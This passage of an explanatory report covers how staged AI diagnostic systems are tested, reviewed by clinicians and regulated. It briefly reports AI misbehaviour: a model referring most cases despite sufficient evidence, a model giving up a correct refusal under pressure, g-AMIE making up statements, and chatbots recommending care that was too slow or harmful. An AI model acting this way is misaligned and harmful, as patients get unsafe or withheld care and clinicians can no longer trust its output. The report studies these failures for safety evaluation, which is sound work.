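A system can also avoid an error by abstaining, which means declining to give a diagnosis and referring the patient to a doctor. Abstaining isn't one of MAI-DxO's three actions. SDBench gives credit only for a correct diagnosis, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than a referral.

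A rule for abstaining needs to compare two harms. Let $w$ be the harm of a wrong diagnosis and $k$ the harm of a referral, including the delay, the doctor's time and the doctor's own errors. If $p$ is the probability that the system's diagnosis is right, it should refer the patient when

$$(1 - p) \times w > k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{k}{w}$$

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should diagnose only when the diagnosis has at least a 90% chance of being correct. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%.

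In this example, the system diagnoses 1,000 patients. It is 95% sure of its diagnosis for 500 of them, 80% sure for 300 and 50% sure for 200, and its probabilities are correct. The last two columns give the total harm, counting each referral as one unit of harm.

| Rule | Referred | Wrong diagnoses | Harm if an error counts 10 | Harm if an error counts 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose everyone | 0 | 185 | 1,850 | 740 |
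| Refer below 75% | 200 | 85 | 1,050 | 540 |
| Refer below 90% | 500 | 25 | 750 | 600 |

The stricter rule sends 300 more patients to a doctor to avoid 60 wrong diagnoses, so it is better only for the more harmful errors. A system could use different thresholds for different diseases, but this is safe only if its probabilities are accurate. If it gave its diagnoses for the middle group a 95% probability of being right, it would not refer those 300 patients under either rule, and 60 of them would get a wrong diagnosis.

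Real models can be too cautious as well as too bold. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 340 correct diagnoses and 60 wrong ones per 1,000 patients. It left the other 600 for somebody else to diagnose, although each case eventually contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. A hospital with plenty of specialists might accept this, but one that bought the system because it had too few would benefit much less.

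Asking a model to be careful is an unreliable way to set the balance between answering and referring. In Handler and colleagues' study, models given a cautious prompt still answered nearly half of the questions that had no correct option. A model that first declines to answer can also do so when pressed, as one did when researchers kept asking it about blank images. Pressing for an answer can't reverse a referral made by a separate program that compares an adjusted confidence score with a fixed threshold.

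Disagreement between several runs is another possible trigger for a referral, but it is less reliable when the runs share errors, as the table of shared errors shows. If the system refers every patient on whom the three runs disagree, it refers 48% of patients when errors are independent and only 27% when half are shared. With shared errors, the diagnoses it doesn't refer are about nine times as likely to be wrong, although the system looks more efficient because it settles more cases by itself. Developers need to check unanimous answers against known diagnoses before treating agreement as a sign of safety.

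A referral also has to state how urgent it is and why. Suppose a patient has a sudden headache and the system can't tell a migraine from a bleed around the brain. A message that reads only "diagnosis uncertain" could leave this patient in the same queue as someone with an unexplained rash. The system should send the patient to an emergency department immediately and tell the doctors there that it hasn't ruled out a bleed.

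## Testing the whole sequence before and during use

A hospital could approve an image reader, a test-choosing model and a diagnostic model after testing each separately and still have an unsafe system, because each stage changes which patients and inputs the later ones receive.

Suppose a company validates a program that detects lung clots on CT scans, using patients whose doctors ordered the scan. Of these patients, 20% have a clot. The program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so 69% of its positive readings are correct. A staged diagnostic system then uses the same program but orders scans much more freely, so only 4% of the patients it scans have a clot. The share of positive readings that are correct falls to 27%, even though the program's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

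### Six kinds of test, in order

A sensible programme starts with tests that put no patient at risk:

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage tests | How often one stage errs when its inputs are good | How it handles another stage's mistakes |
| End-to-end tests on past cases | How often the system reaches the right diagnosis from its own lists and requests | What unrecorded tests would have found |
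| Fault injection | Whether the system notices a bad result and recovers | How often such faults occur in the hospital |
| Silent trial | Whether the system copes with live, incomplete data | How doctors would react to its advice |
| Supervised prospective trial | Whether patients do better or worse | Rare harms, and how the system behaves without supervision |
| Monitoring in use | Changes over time, and harms too rare for a trial | Missed diseases that nobody later looks for |

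In an end-to-end test, each stage works from the previous stage's output, including its mistakes. Running the same cases with expert inputs (oracle substitution) helps show where accuracy is lost. The test should also require the system to make specific requests. In Schwethelm and colleagues' benchmark, an agent has to name the body part to be examined. In Hager and colleagues' older benchmark, one request returned the notes of the whole examination, so an agent could receive a finding it had not specifically requested.

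The case description can also reveal the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined cases built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. In one set of case texts, 32% contained a diagnosis term, including 53% of the histories and 19% of the chief complaints. Some of these terms named chronic conditions that the patient already knew about. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes a related weakness in Ferber and colleagues' test of MIRA, where the simulated patients' statements also drew on discharge summaries. Developers can mask the diagnosis terms. They can also run the agent without laboratory results, and if its accuracy hardly falls, the results weren't contributing much.

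Fault injection means deliberately giving the system a wrong, missing or delayed result in a case with a known diagnosis. Bao and colleagues removed the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that rise in the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. Decision2Care's accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. A careful doctor would also be less sure without those results, so the drop isn't necessarily a flaw. It matters more whether the system requests the tests again, becomes less confident, or confidently names another disease. If the top diagnosis is wrong, the accuracy score is the same whether the system was unsure or confident.

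To simulate a wrong result, developers can swap one patient's scan for another's. To simulate a delayed one, they can hold back a troponin result for several rounds and check whether the system waits, treats the test as negative, or reconsiders its diagnosis when the result arrives. They should run each altered case and its unaltered copy several times, because a model's answers can vary between runs.

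The hospital has to supply the frequency of real faults. If 0.5% of its results are wrong and each patient has seven tests, about 3.4% of patients get at least one wrong result. If 40% of injected faults lead to a wrong final diagnosis, the hospital should expect about 14 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients from wrong test results.

### Tests that nobody ordered

A system tested on past records can't get a real result for a test that no doctor ordered. These cases are the most worth testing because the system's choice of test differs from the doctors'.

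One remedy is to invent the result, as SDBench does. If the simulator is given the diagnosis, its results may fit the disease too well. Withholding the diagnosis makes them fit too poorly. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain history have disease C, and the system orders a perfect test for it. A simulator given only the history will return a positive result about 20% of the time, whether or not this patient has C. The system then looks bad even though it ordered the right test. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* uses a simulator that can run with or without the diagnosis. Comparing an agent's scores in the two settings shows how much they depend on the simulator having the diagnosis.

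A second remedy is to allow only tests that the patient had. The results are real, but they come from patients whose doctors saw a reason to test. Suppose 1,000 people have a sudden headache. Doctors scan 300 of them and find a bleed around the brain in 30. Of the 700 they don't scan, seven also have a bleed. In a replay limited to the scanned patients, one scan in ten finds a bleed, but if a system scanned everyone, only one scan in 27 would. The replay also leaves out the seven patients whom a better system could have helped. If their records say "migraine" and the developers include them, a system that correctly suspects a bleed is marked wrong.

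The third remedy is to carry out the tests the system asks for on new patients. This gives the best evidence, but doctors will refuse requests that seem dangerous or pointless, and some patients will decline. Results will therefore be missing most often for the system's most unusual requests. The tests can also cause harm. For many blood tests, a hospital can avoid most of these problems by storing part of a sample it has already taken and later running the tests the system requests on it. For a scan or a biopsy, researchers could assign patients at random to the system's choice or the doctor's, but only where both choices are medically acceptable.

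### When only suspicious results get checked

Even when a result is real, evaluators need a reliable final diagnosis to compare it with. Verification bias occurs when patients with suspicious results are more likely than others to get the confirming test.

Suppose the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, 100 of them ill, take a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. Doctors send everyone who tests positive for a confirming test, but only a random tenth of those who test negative.

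| | All patients | Patients who had the confirming test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill, positive | 90 | 90 |
| Ill, negative | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy, positive | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, negative | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

Counting only the confirmed patients would make the test appear to miss almost nobody and raise far too many false alarms. Because doctors chose the tenth at random, researchers can correct this by counting each confirmed negative ten times. In ordinary care, doctors choose the patients who still look ill. If six of the 82 confirmed negatives were ill because doctors chose this way, the same correction would count them as 60, and sensitivity would appear to be only 60%.

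In a staged system the problem is worse, because the tests the system requests help decide who gets the confirming test. If it diagnoses migraine in a patient with a brain bleed and stops testing, nobody looks for the bleed, and the record may count the case as a success. A trial therefore needs to give the confirming test to a random sample of the patients the system classifies as healthy. Where the test is too dangerous, researchers can instead follow those patients long enough for a missed disease to become apparent.

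### What to measure besides accuracy

A trial of a staged system needs at least these measures:

| Measure | What to count |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous diseases missed | Patients with each dangerous disease who get a harmless diagnosis or go home |
| False alarms | Serious diagnoses and urgent referrals per 1,000 people with nothing serious |
| Tests per patient | All requests, including repeats and those that doctors refused |
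| Harm from tests | Complications, radiation, and procedures that followed a false positive or an incidental finding |
| Time to diagnosis | Hours from arrival to the correct diagnosis, including the wait for results |
| Differences between groups | Each of the above by age, sex, ethnicity and language |

Overall accuracy can be good while the first of these is poor. According to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*, OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of cases physicians considered emergencies. It handled stroke well but sometimes failed to send people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, to an emergency department. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also describes NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and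 specialists. Across 31 models, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's safety correlated only moderately with its scores on other AI and medical knowledge benchmarks.

Rare misses require very large trials. Suppose a dangerous disease affects one patient in 200, and a hospital wants to be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 5% of the people who have it. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses among $n$ ill patients would be $0.95^n$. This falls below 5% when

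$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

So the trial needs 59 ill patients, which means enrolling about 11,800 patients in total, and the system can't miss any of the 59. If the hospital wants to allow one miss, it needs 93 ill patients and 18,600 in total. Even a good system could easily fail the smaller trial, because with a true miss rate of 2% it has only a 30% chance of catching all 59.

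Collecting 59 known cases from past records is much cheaper, and a hospital should do that first. But those cases will leave out patients whose disease every doctor missed.

### From a silent trial to a supervised one

A silent trial runs the system on live patients' data without showing its output to those who treat them. It can expose practical faults that don't appear in a tidy archive, such as a blood result that reaches the software an hour after the doctor needs it. But a silent trial can fully test a staged system only until the system requests a test that the doctors didn't order. If the system requests five tests and the doctors independently order each with a probability of 70%, it receives all five results for only 17% of patients. Its first list and first request are still worth studying, since they don't depend on the missing results.

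Researchers also have to decide in advance what to do if the silent system flags a possible fatal disease that the doctors seem to have missed. Someone outside the treating team could review these warnings and tell the doctors when necessary.

In a supervised prospective trial, the people giving care see the system's advice, and a clinician must approve each test before the hospital does it. Researchers should record refused requests as well as approved ones. Otherwise, a system that often requests dangerous tests could look safe because clinicians refused them.

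### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In the published prospective studies of AMIE and AI Consult, the AI couldn't order tests. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMIE, Google's system, interviewed 100 adults by text chat between April and November 2025. The patients had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic within the next five days. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit. The study had no control group.

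A physician watched every chat over a video call and could stop it for safety reasons. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions, once to rule out a possible emergency. No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The clinic had also screened out people who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. So the result is little evidence of how AMIE would handle a patient in immediate danger.

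For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Three doctors established the final diagnoses from the patients' charts eight weeks later, but a diagnostic test had confirmed only 46. The others were presumptive, often because the patient got better. The three doctors didn't see AMIE's output, but the clinicians who wrote the charts often had, so its suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses that counted as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower for the test-confirmed diagnoses, which is consistent with such influence, but the difference wasn't significant and those cases may have been harder.

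AMIE also drafted plans for tests and treatment, which neither patients nor clinicians saw. Evaluators who didn't know where each plan came from found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the clinicians'. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had no access to the patients' records or a physical examination, which may explain why its plans were broader. The study tested the first stage of a staged system on real patients, but evaluators judged AMIE's choice of tests only from its written plans.

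### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult has had a much larger test of whether its advice helps patients. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o for clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. The tool reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. It can comment on tests, but the clinical officers decide which ones to order.

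Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases from an early version of the AI decision support tool before developing it further. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reported on the second version. According to OpenAI, the study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

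A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. It randomised officers instead of patients because an officer couldn't realistically switch between the two ways of working. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

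Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failure was more common with the tool before adjustment and less common after it, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and only 90 with the tool. Neither result establishes a benefit. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

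These results are compatible with the earlier fall in errors. The first study counted clinicians' mistakes in care, while the trial measured what happened to patients, about 98% of whom had no treatment failure with or without AI Consult. The trial's two-week follow-up was also too short for some missed diseases to cause trouble. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credited AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she thought she would otherwise have missed. A defect like that could go unnoticed for more than two weeks.

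The trial did find better notes. The odds that reviewers considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the improvement doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, officers followed the tool's advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of these visits, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

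Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. This is reassuring, but the trial was far too small to compare rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Microsoft's hospital study

MAI-DxO has no published results from live patients. Microsoft plans a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. EconoTimes reported on 24 October 2026 that the company had given no start date, and Begeek also described the study as planned. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean report from the day before, described the study as already under way in emergency and hospital settings.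 The later reports make it more likely that the partners had only announced it.

None of these reports states whether the hospital will carry out the tests that MAI-DxO requests. If doctors order only what they would have ordered anyway, the study will have no results for the other tests the system requests. The study could still compare the system's questions and first lists with the physicians', but it couldn't show whether the panel's choice of tests works outside a simulation.

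### Reporting standards

Four reporting checklists cover parts of this programme. STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, TRIPOD-LLM to studies of language models, DECIDE-AI to the first small clinical evaluations of a decision-support system, and CONSORT-AI to randomised trials. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM for the AMIE study, and Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI. These checklists list what researchers should report, so a study can satisfy every item and still have a weak design.

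None of the four checklists specifically covers a system that chooses which tests to order. STARD-AI suits a test that every patient takes in the same way, but a staged system can order different tests for two patients with the same disease. DECIDE-AI probably best fits a staged system's first supervised use. Whichever checklist researchers use, they should also publish, for each patient, every test the system requested, whether each result was real or invented, which requests went unanswered and why the system stopped.

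### Monitoring and model updates

Once a system is in use, a hospital can collect data on far more patients than any trial, but a rise in the miss rate still takes a long time to detect. Suppose a hospital sees 20,000 patients a year, and the dangerous disease again affects one in 200. If the system's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected number of missed patients rises from five to ten a year. Over three months, that is a rise from about one to two or three, which could easily happen by chance.

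The hospital should therefore also watch figures that change faster, such as the number of tests per patient, the share of scans that find something, and the share of requests that clinicians refuse. The model's confidence is a poor warning sign, because in the AMIE study it rose during the conversation whether or not the final list of diagnoses was correct. To find missed diagnoses, the hospital could phone a random sample of patients two weeks later, as the Kenyan researchers did. The calls would also reach patients who had since gone to another hospital.

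Changing the model means repeating much of the testing. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the study can't confirm that with only about 50 patients per model. At an accuracy of 56%, the margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be about 19 percentage points. Newer models can also do worse than older ones, as GPT-5.5 did on the journal cases with a simple prompt.

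Hospitals can't run a large trial for every update. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). By then, GPT-4o was long out of date. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

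A practical rule is to lock the model version and rerun the end-to-end and fault-injection tests before any change, including a new prompt or image reader. The old and new versions should run on the same stored cases. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors but misdiagnoses 25 cases the old one got right. Accuracy rises by 1.5 points, but if five of those 25 cases are ruptured aneurysms, the hospital should keep the old version. An update that passes can then run silently beside the old version, without affecting care, before it is used on patients under supervision. If the update orders different tests, the silent run will lack some of the results it needs, so those new choices require supervised testing on patients.

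## Review by clinicians and the rules that rely on it

Supervised trials and much of the law on medical software depend on clinicians noticing a system's mistakes in time. How reliably they do so depends on when they review its work and what evidence the system has collected by then.

### Four chances to intervene

Suppose a patient has a sudden headache and a staged diagnostic system takes the case. A clinician can step in at four points:

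| Point | What a reviewer can catch | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first list | A missing disease, or a symptom the system misunderstood | A few minutes, plus time to question the patient |
| Before a test | A dangerous, needless or missing test | A delay in every round |
| When a result comes in | A misread scan, a wrong unit, another patient's blood sample | A specialist's time for each image |
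| Before the diagnosis | A conclusion that contradicts the record | One review per patient, and another round if a test is missing |

When clinicians review the first list, no one has yet spent money on tests or exposed the patient to radiation. But they have little information at that stage, and a clinician who only reads the list can't tell whether the patient forgot to mention something. Review before each test is the only kind that can stop a dangerous procedure. In an emergency, though, delaying a scan by 20 minutes to get approval can do more harm than performing an unnecessary one.

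The last review is the easiest to organise, but the reviewer sees only the evidence that the system collected. Suppose a patient has a bleed in the brain, but the system's leading diagnosis is migraine. It records a normal examination and normal blood tests, and never orders a head scan. Nothing in the file contradicts migraine, so the reviewer has to notice that a scan is missing. If the system had ordered a scan and misread it, the reviewer could open the images and see the bleed. If the system also ordered tests that could only support migraine, the file will look more complete than it is.

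In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system misdiagnosed 331. In 235 of these cases it never obtained a decisive result, and in the other 96 it misread or misused one. If a final reviewer catches 60% of the later errors and none of the earlier ones, 58 more patients get the right diagnosis. If a reviewer of lists and test orders catches only 40% of the earlier errors, 94 cases are corrected at that stage, and 82 of those patients get the right diagnosis after the later stages make their usual mistakes. So a reviewer who catches a smaller share of errors can still correct more diagnoses by looking earlier. Early review takes 100 hours of clinicians' time, at three rounds per patient and two minutes per review, compared with 83 hours for one five-minute review per patient at the end.

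A hospital can make omissions easier to notice. Reviewers could write down their own list of diseases and tests before they open the system's. The system could also list the dangerous diseases that fit the complaint, the test that would exclude each one, and whether the patient has had that test. A line that reads "bleed around the brain: no scan" is hard to overlook, but the list helps only with the diseases on it.

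### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when their own evidence should make them doubt it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. A clinician who doesn't notice a missing scan makes an error of omission. The experiments below mostly measure errors of commission.

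*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

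| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study included no readings made without a suggestion, so part of the gap in accuracy between readings with correct and incorrect suggestions may be due to the correct ones helping.

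Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study from Lahore University of Management Sciences, had physicians trained in the use of AI diagnose written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice that one group received. According to a newsletter by Patel, that group scored 14 points lower than the other, which scored 84.9%. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the harm done by the errors, although Patel attributes the drop to "AI exposure".

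Explanations don't reliably help either. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model, in an experiment summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). The clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

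Some agreement with wrong AI advice is coincidence, because doctors and models find many of the same cases hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how much in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its possible diagnoses in only some. When its leading suggestions were wrong, physicians who could see them gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. So more than half of the agreement that looked like deference would probably have happened anyway, and the remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

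With the same assistant, one of the physician's three diagnoses was right in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it, and consultations took about 11% longer. That comparison favours the assistant, because the unaided physicians weren't allowed any reference material. The company that makes the assistant is one of the paper's listed affiliations.

The total harm from automation bias depends on how often the advice is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial with pathologists, the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists did worse with AI in 32 readings, 12 of which involved adopting a wrong prediction, but they improved more often than they got worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells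 in a sample was above 25%, and in 67 of 560 assessments they reversed their judgement to agree with the AI. These reversals corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what leads doctors to abandon their own answer for an AI's. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI tool that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

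In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged the sources generously. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about relying on showing reviewers the system's sources as a safeguard.

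### Doctors with a model and the model alone

If a system is usually more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer has to know when to overrule it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the median score was only slightly higher for physicians with GPT-4 (76%) than for those without it (74%), a difference that could easily be chance.

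A second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025, tested decisions about treatment and further care. The 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 and took about two minutes longer per case. With its help, they did about as well as GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from Everett and colleagues in 2026. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI weren't clearly better than the AI by itself.

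These trials probably understate what a reviewer can add in a clinic. The physicians and models worked from the same written cases, so the physicians had no information that the models lacked. At the bedside, a clinician can see that the patient is grey and sweating, or ask a relative what happened. But stronger models leave a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones, as they do for a challenger on a panel.

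### AMIE with a physician's signature

Guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE) is a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A separate agent checks each of its messages for such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with the history, a list of diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. This review comes after the first list of diagnoses and before any test.

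*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement in 60 scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them.

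The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. Physicians spent about 40% less time on a review than on a full consultation by text in an earlier study.

The reviewers' edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 scenarios, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in 43. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its list of possible diagnoses, and some of this result may reflect the independent raters' preference for longer notes. But the raters also approved of the reviewers' decisions in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios.

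Review was more useful in other ways. Physicians consistently corrected statements that g-AMIE had made up, and often added important tests or called for more urgent care. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can notice a missing test. But the physicians reviewed the cases early, before any results could make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. Nobody carried out the added tests, so the study can't show how many would have been decisive.

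The reviewers didn't know which notes came from an AI, so the study also couldn't measure whether they would defer more to a machine than to a person. Hiding the source wouldn't stop wrong advice from misleading them, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made readers less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

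### Loosening review in Utah

Having a physician approve every decision limits how much work a system can save, so developers want to reduce review as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and photograph their faces, and the AI recommends a topical treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that other drugs require one of the company's clinicians.

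*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

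A record without serious events is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If none occur in $n$ patients, the true rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for missed diseases. That is 3.0% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. If the service then grew to 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 serious events.

The final stage would be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain a serious error. Each of those five has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that the sample contains none of them. The rule about side effects helps with errors that cause obvious trouble.

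Agreement with physicians also depends on which physicians the company asks. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals, rising to 97% after a second physician's review. A second review could therefore determine whether an AI meets a 95% target. Automation bias could also inflate agreement if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

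Acne is a sensible place to try this because serious harm is unlikely and a reviewer can see most of the relevant evidence in the photographs and questionnaire. Nolla's AI prescribes treatments but doesn't order tests. If a hospital used the same schedule for a staged system, physicians could approve 100 diagnoses in a row without noticing that the system should have ordered other tests. The hospital would also need to examine or follow up some patients independently of the system before it loosened review.

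### How US rules apply to each stage

In the United States, diagnostic software is generally a medical device under the FDA's authority, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as ECG machines.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and guidelines.
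3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It isn't legally binding, but its examples cover most of the stages:

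| Stage | Can be exempt, or free from enforcement | Regulated as a device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing diagnoses | A list based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which a clinician finalises | A list based on how an abnormality looks in an image |
| Choosing tests | A prioritised list of tests for a clinician to consider | Probably, software that orders tests by itself |
| Reading results | A summary of a radiologist's written findings | Analysis of a scan, an ECG tracing or a pathology slide |
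| Revising | Advice based on daily blood results | Analysis of repeated troponin values over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack |
| Stopping | A single diagnosis, when the alternatives are highly improbable | An alert for a stroke or sepsis |

The guidance has no example of software that orders tests without a clinician, but such software should fail the third criterion because it would replace the clinician's judgement. The guidance also changes how the FDA treats single diagnoses. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA now chooses not to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

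A system that works only with text and suggests tests to a clinician in an ordinary clinic could therefore avoid FDA review. It would become a device if it read the scans itself, advised patients directly, or supported urgent decisions, even if it still used only text. The guidance gives the example of software that uses written ECG findings and blood enzymes to identify a possible heart attack. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when clinicians have no time to consider other information.

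One product can combine functions that the FDA regulates with functions that are exempt. The FDA might then examine how well the product reads head scans, but not how well it decides who needs a scan. Its review would leave out the steps at which multi-stage systems miss many patients.

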